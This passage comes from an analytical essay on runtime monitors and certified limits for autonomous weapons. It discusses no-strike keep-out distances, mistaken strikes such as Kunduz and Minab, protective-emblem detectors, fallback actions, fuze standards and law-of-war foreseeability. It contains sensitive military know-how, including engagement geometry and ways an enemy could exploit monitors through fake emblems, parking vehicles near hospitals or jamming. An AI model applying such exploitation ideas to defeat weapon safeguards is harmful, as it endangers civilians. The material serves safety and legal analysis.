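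The Joint Chiefs also require a separate *restricted target list* of lawful military targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, for example with a particular kind of weapon. Each entry gives the restriction, the reason for it and the person who can approve an attack. A monitor could enforce many of these restrictions by checking for a valid approval, as it does for any other release of force. Mixing this list with the no-strike list would be dangerous, because an approval to attack a restricted target must never permit an attack on a hospital.

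The instruction does not forbid attacks near a listed site. Staff estimate the likely damage to the site, and the commander weighs that damage against the military advantage. A monitor that rejects every aim point within a fixed distance of a listed site is therefore stricter than the American rules. The fixed distance makes the rule simple enough for a machine to check.

### Calculating the keep-out distance

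The monitor enlarges the outline of each protected site and refuses any aim point inside the enlarged outline. For the loitering munition and the hospital in its search box, the distance might be:

25 m (weapon effects) + 10 m (aiming error) + 15 m (map error) = 50 m

The first number is the greatest distance at which the warhead's explosion can damage the hospital. The second is the greatest distance by which the munition misses its aim point, and the third is the greatest error in the hospital's listed outline.

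To see why the sum is enough, suppose the monitor approves an aim point more than 50 m from the hospital's listed outline. The building may be up to 15 m closer than the map shows, and the munition may land up to 10 m closer to it than the aim point. That still leaves more than 25 m between the impact and the building, so the hospital is out of range of the damage.

Adding the errors assumes that both are at their worst and in the same direction. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 18 m and a total of 43 m. This allows attacks on slightly more ground but gives up the guarantee, because both errors will sometimes be large at the same time.

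The weapon's effects matter more than either error. A radius of 25 m might cover serious damage to a building, but fragments can injure people in the open much further away. With the 200 m fragment radius considered for the geofence, the keep-out distance becomes 225 m. The table assumes that each site is an 80 m by 60 m rectangle and that the enlarged outlines lie within the 4 km box and do not overlap.

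| Keep-out distance | Share of the box lost to one site | Share lost to fifty sites |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.2% | 8% |
| 225 m | 1.4% | 71% |

The larger distance barely restricts the attacker in open country, but in a town with many schools and clinics it would rule out most of the box.

The list also has to contain each site's outline, not just its centre point. A circle with a 50 m radius around the centre of this hospital only just reaches its corners, so the monitor would approve an aim point 51 m from the centre, which could be 11 m from the end wall. The Joint Chiefs ask for corner points as well as a centre. They also warn that coordinates from images with a resolution of 5 or 10 m are too inaccurate for automated tools. Each entry records how staff obtained its coordinates, so a monitor could allow a larger map error for sites with poorer sources.

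As with the geofence, the monitor also has to allow for error in the munition's own position and for a target that moves during the dive.

Engineers could verify the whole calculation with the methods they use for geofences, and so prove that the monitor never approves an aim point within 50 m of any outline in its file. This proof would not establish that the munition never damages a hospital unless every hospital is in the file and every outline is accurate to 15 m.

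If the no-strike list is empty, no aim point is within 50 m of a listed outline, so the monitor approves every attack and its proof still holds. Designers can prevent this by having the monitor keep the warhead unarmed unless a complete, recent list with a valid digital signature is loaded. They can also verify that the monitor follows this rule, but a valid signature does not guarantee that the entries are correct.

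### Strikes that a correct check would and would not have stopped

Four past strikes illustrate different errors in a list or its use.

| Error | Case | What a keep-out check would have done | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loaded the list | Kunduz, 2015 | Refused, if it had the list | No arming without a current list |
| Wrong coordinates | Belgrade, 1999 | Approved | A second, independent source for each location |
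| Entry out of date | Minab, 2026 | Approved, if the database recorded the school only as a military site | An expiry date on every record |
| Nobody listed the site | Al-Jinah, 2017 | Approved | A fresh survey of the area before the attack |

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given its coordinates to the US military. According to the military's investigation, the crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike data. They were looking for another building, but the coordinates they entered led them to an open field. The hospital was a large building nearby that roughly matched the description they had, and they mistook it for their target.

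About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but they did not notice the match. Software compares coordinates much more reliably than a person working under pressure, so Kunduz is strong evidence for building the check into the weapon. The check needs only a building's location, so it would have worked even though the crew had misidentified the hospital.

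The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, is a harder case. It killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had intended to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but had used an unsuitable method to work out its location from a street address. Staff checked the target against databases of protected sites, but these still listed the embassy at a former address, so they found no conflict.

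A monitor using the same databases would have made the same mistake. Its 15 m allowance for map error covers an outline drawn slightly out of place, but not an embassy that has moved to another part of the city. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort", but that it had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

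On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has recorded at least 157 dead, including 123 children. A US official told The Intercept (2026) that American forces had used long outdated coordinates and mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Orenstein (2026) writes in *When Intelligence Fails* that the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labelled the building as military when the agency passed it to the command running the war, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

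American procedures should have caught the error. According to the Oman Observer's version of the article, officers are expected to check old agency data against newer images. Under the 2015 instruction, commands should also use images no more than 90 days old when they estimate damage to civilians, or 180 days if the commander allows it. A footnote specifies that this sets no deadline for updating the database itself.

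The targeting software contained warnings about old data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". A monitor could enforce such warnings by blocking any strike on a fixed target whose record nobody had re-verified within 90 days. This would probably have stopped the strike, unless somebody under the same pressure had entered a new date without looking at new images.

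These accounts come mostly from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has been slow to release its findings. Egypt Independent reported that the investigation reached US Central Command in April, and quoted an official who traced the failures back several years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that senators were still demanding the findings in July. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials intended to wait until after the November elections to release them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

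Minab also shows why staff need to record a protected building separately from the base around it. The Joint Chiefs require this and tell staff to assume that a school or clinic inside a base is protected unless intelligence confirms otherwise. If staff had created a separate protected record for the school when it opened, that record would have remained alongside the military one, and comparing the two lists could have revealed the conflict.

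The last error is the hardest for a monitor to detect. If nobody has identified a building as a religious site, the list cannot protect it and the file contains nothing for the monitor to check. In March 2017 American aircraft bombed a building in al-Jinah, Syria, where the military said al-Qaeda members were meeting. A military investigation concluded that the strike was lawful, but also that the planners had not recognised the building as part of a mosque complex.

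Such gaps are more likely in small places. When analysts have no target list or engagement zone to work from, the Joint Chiefs tell them to cover the national capital first and towns of under 20,000 people last. The loitering munition has an advantage here, because analysts could examine every building in its 16 km² box on recent images. However, a house that became a clinic last week may look unchanged from above.

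### Checks that look for protected signs

Listing coordinates does little to protect ambulances, medical convoys and surrendering soldiers, because staff cannot list their positions in advance. A weapon could instead use its camera to detect protective signs. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical services. A blue and white shield marks cultural property, three orange circles mark dams and nuclear power stations, and a white flag signals a wish to negotiate or surrender.

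Software that finds these signs in camera images is normally a neural network, so certifying it is as difficult as certifying the target recogniser. The signs are small, and may be dirty, partly hidden or at an awkward angle. If the munition's camera has a 20-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a red cross one metre across is about two pixels wide at 1,000 m, too few to show its shape. At 200 m it is nine pixels wide, but a munition diving at 80 m/s then has two and a half seconds left to recognise the cross and turn away.

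A second network still reduces the risk, but by less than its test results may suggest. Suppose the target recogniser mistakes one ambulance in 200 for an armoured vehicle, and the sign detector misses one red cross in ten. If the errors are independent, both networks fail on one ambulance in 2,000. But both use the same camera, and mud or poor light could mislead them at the same time. If the detector misses half of the ambulances that have already fooled the recogniser, the rate rises to one in 400. Testers therefore need to measure the detector on the recogniser's mistakes, not only on ambulance pictures in general.

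Surrender is harder to recognise than a painted sign. Soldiers may raise their hands, wave a white cloth or drop their weapons, and the crew of an armoured vehicle may stop and climb out. The detector would have to interpret behaviour over several seconds, and soldiers who want to surrender to a munition have no reliable way to know which behaviour it will recognise.

A missing sign does not make an attack lawful either. A hospital is protected because of what it does, and the emblem only makes that protection visible. The Kunduz investigation noted that the hospital had no red cross or similar emblem that the crew could easily see at night. A sign detector would probably have allowed that attack, while a coordinate check would have blocked it. Ordinary schools have no protective emblem in the law of armed conflict, so a detector would have helped in Minab only if it could recognise a school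 from its appearance.

### Galliott and Scholz's proposal

A sign detector may be worth installing even though nobody can certify it as a dependable monitor. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that there is a moral imperative to install one. They propose "minimally-just autonomy", which uses AI to prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender. Galliott thinks fears about speculative AI have held back improvements that could make existing weapons comply better with the law.

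Using AI only to refuse attacks has a logical advantage over using it to choose targets. If a person selects the target and the AI can only refuse the attack, every attack that goes ahead would also have gone ahead without the AI. A poor detector may refuse too many attacks or too few, but it cannot add a new target as long as the weapon does something harmless after a refusal. This applies equally to a missile that a person aims and to the loitering munition with its learned recogniser.

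The argument assumes that operators take as much care with the detector as they did without it. Suppose operators choose a protected target by mistake in one attack in 1,000, and the detector catches 80 percent of those mistakes. The rate of uncaught mistakes falls to one in 5,000. If the operators come to rely on the detector and make five times as many mistakes, that rate returns to one in 1,000. A military that adopted the proposal would need to record how often the detector intervened, because a rise could mean that operators were becoming careless.

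The proposal therefore complements a coordinate check, which offers a guarantee for places that staff have listed correctly. The detector may save an ambulance or a new clinic that no list contains, though it can't guarantee this. The two can work independently, and the weapon should attack only if both allow it.

### What if the enemy paints a red cross on a tank?

One objection is that enemies would misuse the signs. If a munition never attacks a vehicle with a red cross, an enemy could protect a tank by painting a red cross on it. People can be deceived in the same way, but a soldier may notice that the supposed ambulance is firing a gun. A detector trained only to find crosses would block the attack every time, and an enemy could test the trick until it worked.

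Additional Protocol I already forbids improper use of the protective emblems. It also forbids *perfidy*, which includes pretending to be protected in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. These rules give militaries grounds to punish offenders, but they do not help a munition distinguish a false cross from a real one.

A better reply from supporters of the proposal is that a mistake by a weapon without a detector may harm patients, while an enemy who deceives the detector makes the attacker lose one opportunity. The attacker can then send a person or another sensor to look more closely, and a commander who confirms that the vehicle is a tank can attack it with a weapon that has no detector.

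This reply works while misuse is rare. If an enemy painted crosses on all 40 of its vehicles in the area, the munition would attack none of them, and the commander would have a strong reason to switch the detector off. Crews of real ambulances would then lose its protection. Designers could let an officer override the detector for one confirmed vehicle, but people in a hurry might misuse the override, just as warnings were ignored before the Minab strike.

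Coordinate checks can be abused in a similar way. An enemy who learns that the keep-out distance is 50 m can park an armoured vehicle 40 m from the hospital, where this munition will never attack it. Using a hospital to shield military vehicles is unlawful, but it easily defeats the monitor. Keeping the distance secret would help only until the enemy worked it out from which vehicles survived.

### A digital emblem

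Computer networks pose a similar problem, because a painted red cross can't mark a hospital's server as protected. The Joint Chiefs already allow staff to put the networks of protected sites on a no-strike list, although in 2015 they had no standard procedure for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been developing a "digital emblem" that would mark such systems as protected from cyber operations. It set out the idea in *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (2022).

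One design, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), relies on digital signatures. An organisation such as a hospital publishes a signed statement that a particular computer is protected, and authorities such as governments sign statements vouching for the organisation. Anyone can check the signatures, but only someone with the secret key can create them. Attackers must also be able to look for the emblem without revealing that an attack is coming, or they would have a reason not to look.

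The ICRC's project concerns computers and data, but the same method could in principle mark physical sites and vehicles with a signal that a weapon's monitor could read. A hospital could broadcast a digitally signed message containing its outline and an expiry date. Checking a signature is deterministic, so engineers could verify that part of the monitor, which they could not do for a neural network that detects crosses. A new clinic could start broadcasting on the day it opened, without waiting for analysts to add it to the no-strike list.

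Signatures would also make some kinds of abuse harder. An enemy could record the hospital's message and replay it from a tank 3 km away, but the monitor would reject it because the tank was outside the signed outline. An ambulance is harder to handle because it would have to sign its changing position every few seconds. A soldier who moved an ambulance's transmitter to a tank would have a valid, moving emblem until somebody cancelled the transmitter's key.

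A signature proves only who issued a message, so a government that signs emblems for its own hospitals could also sign one for an ammunition store. Its enemy may then stop trusting any of that government's emblems, unless a neutral body inspects the sites before they receive one. The monitor could never treat a missing signal as permission to attack, because jamming could block the signal and a hospital without a transmitter or power is still protected.

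Broadcasting also reveals the hospital's location to everyone, including forces that attack hospitals deliberately. Medical staff who fear such attacks may prefer to switch the emblem off. Their hospital would then depend again on an entry in a no-strike list and on the people who keep the list up to date.

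## What is the safe action when a weapon must stop?

When a monitor rejects a target or detects that a limit is near, the least harmful fallback depends on the type of weapon and how far the attack has gone. A car can brake and a small drone can usually land, but a weapon may already be falling towards the ground.

### What stopping means for different weapons

An armed drone that has not yet released a weapon can hold fire and fly home with its missiles. The attacker loses a chance to strike but puts nobody near the target in new danger.

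A loitering munition in its final dive cannot hold fire, because it is the projectile. Unless it can climb away, it will hit something within seconds, and the fallback can only change where it hits and whether it explodes.

A mine already in the ground stays dangerous when left alone, and a monitor has no action to interrupt. Making it safe means destroying it or leaving it unable to explode. If a ship under missile attack stops firing, the incoming missile may hit it.

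The proof behind Simplex requires a fallback that works for as long as necessary. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air for a while, but a munition has no runway to return to and its battery eventually runs out. The only state it can stay in indefinitely is on the ground with a warhead that cannot explode. Other fallbacks work only temporarily or help it reach that state.

| Fallback | When it is possible | Harm it can cause |
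|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Before release | The target can go on attacking troops or civilians |
| Loiter | While the battery and a reliable position last | The munition may drift out of its box or lose power over a town |
| Return | While it has enough power to get back | It carries a live warhead over people on the way, and to the crew who recover it |
| Divert | Until shortly before impact | It hits a place that planners wrongly believed to be empty |
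| Disarm | If the fuze allows it in flight | It still falls on whatever is below, and leaves explosive for somebody to find |
| Self-destruct | While the warhead can still fire | Blast and fragments reach anyone close enough |

Some of these fallbacks leave less time for the mission. A munition launched from 20 km away needs almost seven minutes to fly back at 50 m/s, so it must reserve a sixth of the energy it would otherwise use for a 40-minute search.

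Diverting requires planners to find an empty place before launch. Suppose they choose a field in the middle of the 4 km box. The field is 2.8 km from each corner, and the munition can fly that far in under a minute with its motor running. If the motor fails at a height of 300 m, the munition can glide only about 2.4 km, so it cannot reach the field from the corners. Planners would need a second field or a higher minimum altitude.

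### The point of no return

Suppose the munition is diving at 80 m/s when the monitor detects a civilian beside the target. To protect the civilian, the munition must land at least 50 m away. If it can accelerate sideways at a m/s², the time it needs to move y metres to the side is:

t = √(2y / a) = √(2 × 50 / 20) ≈ 2.2 seconds

The munition covers about 180 m in that time. If the monitor detects the civilian any later, the munition cannot miss by 50 m. One second before impact, it can shift its point of impact by only 10 m.

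In practice the decision has to come sooner. If the software needs half a second to confirm what the camera shows and the munition takes another 0.3 seconds to start turning, the limit moves out to about 240 m. At that distance, a red cross one metre wide would be only seven or eight pixels across in the camera image considered earlier.

People and vehicles keep moving after the last moment when the munition can still turn away. If that moment comes 2.2 seconds before impact, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 33 m in the time left. If the warhead is dangerous within 25 m, the monitor has to check for cars within 58 m of the target at that moment.

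A successful diversion moves the explosion 50 m, which does little good if there are people there. Climbing away avoids this risk but offers no extra time, because in a 60-degree dive at the same speed and acceleration, the munition has to start pulling up about 185 m from the target just to clear the ground.

A warhead can be disarmed after it is too late to steer the munition away. If the fuze can make the warhead safe within a tenth of a second, a munition flying at 80 m/s travels only 8 m in that time. If a monitor detects a civilian when the munition is 100 m away, there is no longer time to steer it 50 m aside, but disarming it could still prevent the explosion. The impact would remain dangerous, because a 10 kg munition at that speed has as much kinetic energy as a one-tonne car at 29 km/h. Somebody would also have to dispose of the unexploded warhead.

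An unguided bomb has no fallback once the aircraft releases it, so the monitor can stop the attack only before release. During the 14-second fall from 1,000 m, the same car could travel 210 m. The monitor's check would have to cover everyone who could reach the danger area in that time, but the aircraft's cameras cannot show who will turn into the street ten seconds later.

### Missile defence has no harmless default

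On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, traces the failure to a software error that made the tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

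If a monitor had detected the error as the Scud approached and shut the battery down, it would not have saved anyone, because the Scud would still have landed. Intervening would have helped hours earlier, when the crew could have restarted the computer with no missile in the air.

Firing by mistake can also kill, as it did when a Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003. Such mistakes still happen. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that American forces shot down one of their own F-16s on 4 December 2026 and that the pilot ejected. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March of that year, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024.

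If the crew knew what an approaching object was, they would know whether to fire. In practice they have only a probability. Let p be the probability that the object is an enemy missile, e the chance that an interceptor stops it, D the number of people who will die if it gets through, and F the number who will die if the object is really a friendly or civilian aircraft and the interceptor hits it. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire if:

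p × e × D > (1 − p) × F

Suppose that D is 28, the death toll at Dhahran, and e is 0.8. If the object might instead be a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, firing has the lower expected death toll once p exceeds about 8 percent. If it might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, p has to exceed about 93 percent. Engineers could verify a monitor that applies either threshold, but they can't prove which threshold is right for a particular radar track. The legal test also isn't a count of deaths, because it treats civilians and combatants differently.

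Waiting for more information is safe for a short time. Suppose a missile is 20 km from a ship and approaching at 600 m/s, and the ship's interceptor averages 900 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 4 km away. The ship must launch before the missile is 6.7 km away, which leaves about 22 seconds to see whether the object turns, slows down or answers a challenge. But if the crew use all 22 seconds, they will have no time for a second shot. If each shot independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, having only one shot instead of two raises the chance that the missile gets through from 4 percent to 20 percent.

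### How NASA ranks competing monitors

Several monitors may require different actions at once. NASA worked on this problem with the Federal Aviation Administration and the Pentagon in the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* describes a separate monitor for each danger, such as hitting the ground or another aircraft. A central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the task with the most serious consequences.

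The ranking follows rules that people wrote in advance, which put human safety before property and property before the mission. EVAA may therefore let an uncrewed aircraft be damaged, or even destroy it, to avoid an aircraft with people on board. EVAA's rules also fix what the vehicle may sacrifice, whereas the design Hobbs and colleagues describe only ranks the dangers.

*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* describes EVAA as a runtime assurance architecture that builds on ASTM's F3269 standard and can resolve conflicts between monitors. The team moved from flight tests to simulators during the pandemic, and NASA acknowledges that it could not complete the flight tests. The evidence for the ranking is therefore weaker than the evidence for Auto GCAS, the collision-avoidance system that EVAA adapts for other aircraft.

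A strict ranking can produce odd choices when the dangers are not equally likely. A system that followed it literally would crash a million-dollar drone to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to a person. Designers have to decide how likely a danger must be before it takes priority. Skoog, who led the EVAA project, also worked on Auto GCAS. That system deals with this problem by waiting until the last possible moment to take control.

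A ranking that always puts human safety above the mission would forbid any attack meant to kill people. Designers could exempt lawful targets, but the monitor would then have to recognise them, a task that nobody can yet certify. In missile defence, ranking people above property doesn't settle whether a ship should fire at an aircraft that might be an airliner, because firing could kill the people on the aircraft and holding fire could kill the ship's crew.

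### Triggering a fallback on purpose

An enemy who cannot break into a monitor may still be able to make it intervene. The munition then carries out its fallback as designed, and its attack fails.

An adversary could use jamming to trigger the fallback. If losing the satellite signal for one second makes the munition self-destruct, a jammer that works for one second could destroy every such munition within range. If the munition instead stops attacking and circles using its inertial unit, ten minutes of jamming takes away only ten minutes of search. But after about 13 minutes at the drift rate assumed earlier, no permitted airspace is left and the monitor has to order an irreversible action.

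An enemy might also trigger the fallback on purpose to benefit from what it does. A munition that flies home could lead the enemy to its launch crew. One that always diverts to the same field and disarms gives the enemy a supply of explosives and electronics. If a munition self-destructs wherever it is, an enemy could set it off over a town and blame the attacker. A fake friendly signal could make a ship's crew hold fire and let a real missile through.

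Designers can limit what an enemy gains by having the munition first take an action it can reverse. One alarm could stop an attack, while self-destruction would require two independent alarms. If each alarm sounds falsely on 1 percent of flights, the munition would needlessly stop attacking on about 2 percent of flights but destroy itself on only 0.01 percent. However, a real fault that sets off only one alarm will not trigger self-destruction, so the munition also needs a less drastic way to end its flight.

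This protection disappears if one action by the enemy can cause both alarms. A broad radio jammer, for instance, might block both the satellite signal and the operator's link. Weapon fuze guidelines from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) give a useful test of independence. The failure or "subversion" of one safety feature must not affect the others, and the features must sense different things (velocity and acceleration do not count as different).

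### What fuzes show about certifying a lock

A fuze keeps a warhead safe until after launch and sets it off at the target. It is probably the closest thing existing weapons have to a verified monitor on the release of force.

*Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) reports that fuzes in the First World War mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and that warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. Second World War designs began to require two independent signs of launch, which engineers call environments. An artillery fuze, for example, can use the shock of firing and the spin of the shell. Dropping the shell may reproduce the shock but not the spin. The current American standard, MIL-STD-1316F, also requires a delay after launch so that the warhead does not arm too close to the people who fired it, according to NDIA's *MIL-STD-1316F Requirements*.

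Redington, who works in the US Army's fuze division, lists the acceptable probabilities of accidental arming:

| Stage | Acceptable probability of arming |
|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance from the launcher | 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers calculate these probabilities with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could together cause an accident. If an accident requires two independent locks to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times, the accident happens once in a million times.

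The method treats software much as runtime assurance treats a learned component. Redington explains that analysts can assume complicated software has a 100 percent chance of failing and ignore everything inside it, provided other locks still make an accident rare enough. The calculation in the example becomes 1 × 0.001 × 0.001. The result would be the same if a neural network sent the command to arm, and the fuze would need no assurance about the network because its safety does not rely on the network.

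That only works if the fuze gets its information independently. NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* rejects a design in which the munition's guidance processor signals to the fuze that the munition has accelerated at 10 g for eight seconds. The fuze has to sense the acceleration directly. By the same reasoning, a monitor should not rely on a learned component to determine whether the munition is inside its engagement zone.

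Fuze standards also cover what happens when an attack fails. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition, requires an electrically fired fuze to get rid of its firing energy within 30 minutes after its arming life ends or the fuze fails. It also requires features that help bomb disposal teams make the fuze safe. A wait of up to 30 minutes is more dangerous in a street, where people may come out to see what has landed, than in an empty desert.

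The probabilities in the table apply only until the munition is a safe distance from the launcher. They concern the safety of the soldiers who store, carry and fire the weapon. Beyond that distance, the fuze does not check whether the object ahead is a tank or a bus.

### Treaties that judge weapons by their fallback

States have regulated fallbacks by treaty for more than a century. The 1907 Hague Convention VIII covers sea mines and torpedoes, and *Amended Protocol II* (1996) covers land mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions but exempts some designs, partly because of how they become safe.

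| Weapon | What the treaty requires of its fallback |
|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine at sea | It becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
| Anchored contact mine at sea | It becomes harmless as soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo | It becomes harmless if it misses |
| Anti-personnel mine delivered by artillery, missile or aircraft | No more than 10 percent fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 still work as mines after 120 days |
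| Exempt weapon under the cluster munitions treaty | Every explosive submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature |

The 1907 rules set no failure rate. They also bound states only in wars where every belligerent had joined the treaty. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since. The treaty also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. The history nevertheless finds that the treaty has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

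The 1996 protocol is much closer to an engineering specification. It defines self-destruction as a mechanism that destroys the munition, and self-deactivation as a process that permanently exhausts an essential part, such as a battery. The mines in the table need both. If 1,000 mines just meet the 30-day limit for self-destruction, 100 remain. Self-deactivation, the back-up, may leave no more than one of those 100 working at 120 days, so it has to succeed at least 99 percent of the time.

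Using two independent mechanisms also makes testing easier. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 complete mines without finding one that does. Testing the mechanisms separately, against failure limits of 10 percent and 1 percent, takes 29 and 299 tests without a failure. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the mechanisms are independent, and cold weather, for example, could affect both.

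The protocol bans one fallback that would create a new hazard. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which explodes if somebody tampers with the mine. States may not use a self-deactivating mine if this device can remain active after the mine itself has stopped working, because it could kill a deminer trying to remove the mine. For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no limit on their failure rate.

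*Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010) lists five conditions, all of which a weapon must meet to be exempt from the ban on cluster munitions. Besides having the two electronic features in the table, it must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each must weigh more than 4 kg and be designed to detect and engage a single target object. A rocket that released twelve loitering munitions of 5 kg each would apparently be banned, however reliably they destroyed themselves. Unlike the mine protocol, the exemption sets no failure rate for self-destruction.

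Diplomats have proposed the same idea in the talks on autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, recommends that people be able to deactivate such a weapon in time "and/or" that it include self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. The draft gives no deadline or failure rate. The choice between these measures matters for the loitering munition, because a remote off switch won't work if the enemy jams the radio link, while a self-destruct mechanism works without a link but may detonate the munition above a road.

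These precedents show that states can agree on a fallback in measurable terms, and that reviewers can test it without understanding everything else inside the weapon. For the loitering munition, a regulator could likewise require, for instance, that no more than one in 1,000 still has a working warhead an hour after its search ends. The rule would apply equally whether a neural network or a simple program flew the munition.

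None of these precedents determines whom a weapon may attack. A torpedo that becomes harmless when it misses can still hit a passenger ship, and a mine set to destroy itself after 30 days can kill a child before then. The exemption for cluster munitions requires a submunition to engage a "single target object" but not to distinguish a tank from a school bus. The 1996 protocol puts its failure rates in a technical annex and deals with targets in its main articles. These forbid directing mines against civilians or placing them where the expected civilian harm would be excessive, but give no number for what counts as excessive. Most states have gone further and banned anti-personnel mines under a separate 1997 treaty, which makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves.

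## Does certifying the envelope make the weapon's effects foreseeable?

A certified envelope lets people foresee where a weapon can attack, for how long, and how large the explosion can be, but not how often it will attack the wrong thing. That depends on the learned component, which nobody has certified. The law of armed conflict has rules about both. A reviewer of the loitering munition could use a certificate to answer some questions, but not the most important one, which is how often the munition will choose the wrong target.

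### Who must foresee what

The need for foreseeability follows from rules in Additional Protocol I that people must apply before an attack, when they can only estimate what will happen. The Protocol contains no rule that a weapon must be predictable.

Legal reviewers make the earliest estimate. Their Article 36 review may take place years before anyone fires the weapon, when they don't know the place or the target. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) reports that many lawyers think reviewers need only consider the weapon's "normal expected use" as it appears at the time of the review. For the munition, that would be searching for armoured vehicles in an area with some civilian traffic, so the reviewers must know how the recogniser generally behaves around buses and lorries.

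The commander needs an estimate for the specific area and time of the attack. The proportionality rule in Article 51 and the precautions in Article 57 both refer to the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause. Commanders must judge reasonably on the information available to them, even if their judgement turns out to be wrong. But a commander who has no idea how often the recogniser makes mistakes has no basis for estimating that harm.

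Autonomy also requires the estimate to stay valid for longer. A pilot can look at a target seconds before releasing a bomb, but the munition's commander judges at launch, and that judgement may have to hold for 40 minutes. Kwik notes that unexpected behaviour could make such a judgement obsolete soon after activation.

Article 51 also bans two kinds of indiscriminate attack that depend on the weapon's properties.

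| Provision | What it bans | What people need to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(4)(b) | Attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" | What the weapon will hit |
| Article 51(4)(c) | Attacks with a weapon whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires | How far its effects will spread, and for how long |

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states go further and adopt a new ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or use prevents anyone from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them.

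The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons concerns a weapon's effects, so a weapon would not automatically be banned for using a neural network that nobody can interpret. This helps the case for runtime assurance, which also focuses on effects, but those effects include which vehicle the weapon destroys.

### The case for certifying limits

Gerald Mako makes the legal argument for runtime assurance most directly in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). He writes that weapons reviews have generally dealt with hardware and with software that did not change once the weapon was in service. Learned software needs much more testing, he argues, because reviewers must understand how it behaves across the conditions where commanders are likely to use it. He calls runtime assurance "a concrete technical mechanism for meeting legal expectations of predictability and controllability".

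In his earlier post for the Lieber Institute, Mako describes geofences and abort mechanisms as ways of translating legal rules into technical safeguards. He adds that limits enforced in flight could help commanders judge whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate.

The munition could fly 120 km in a straight line, at 50 m/s for 40 minutes. If reviewers couldn't rely on its navigation, they would have to consider civilians anywhere within that range, an area of about 45,000 km². A reliable geofence reduces this to 16 km², which analysts can examine building by building. The single warhead also limits the worst outcome to one explosion of known size.

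Mako wrongly describes the American standard for weapons reviews as whether a system will behave predictably "in some or all circumstances". In Article 36, those words refer to whether the weapon's use would be prohibited. Reviewers need to predict what a weapon will do before they can judge it, but a predictable weapon can still be unlawful, as a missile would be if it reliably attacked every bus.

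He also concedes that companies may keep their algorithms secret from government reviewers, that jamming makes validation harder, that frequent software updates make it hard to keep records current, and that operators may trust the software too much.

A stronger argument for certified limits is that a monitor can enforce conditions that reviewers can already attach to a weapon. Kwik cites a 2006 Red Cross guide under which reviewers need not simply approve or reject a weapon but may "attach conditions or comments" for commanders to include in rules of engagement or operating procedures. Such a condition normally works only if the people who fire the weapon know about it and follow it. A monitor can apply it even when the crew has forgotten it or, as in Kunduz, has taken off without the necessary data.

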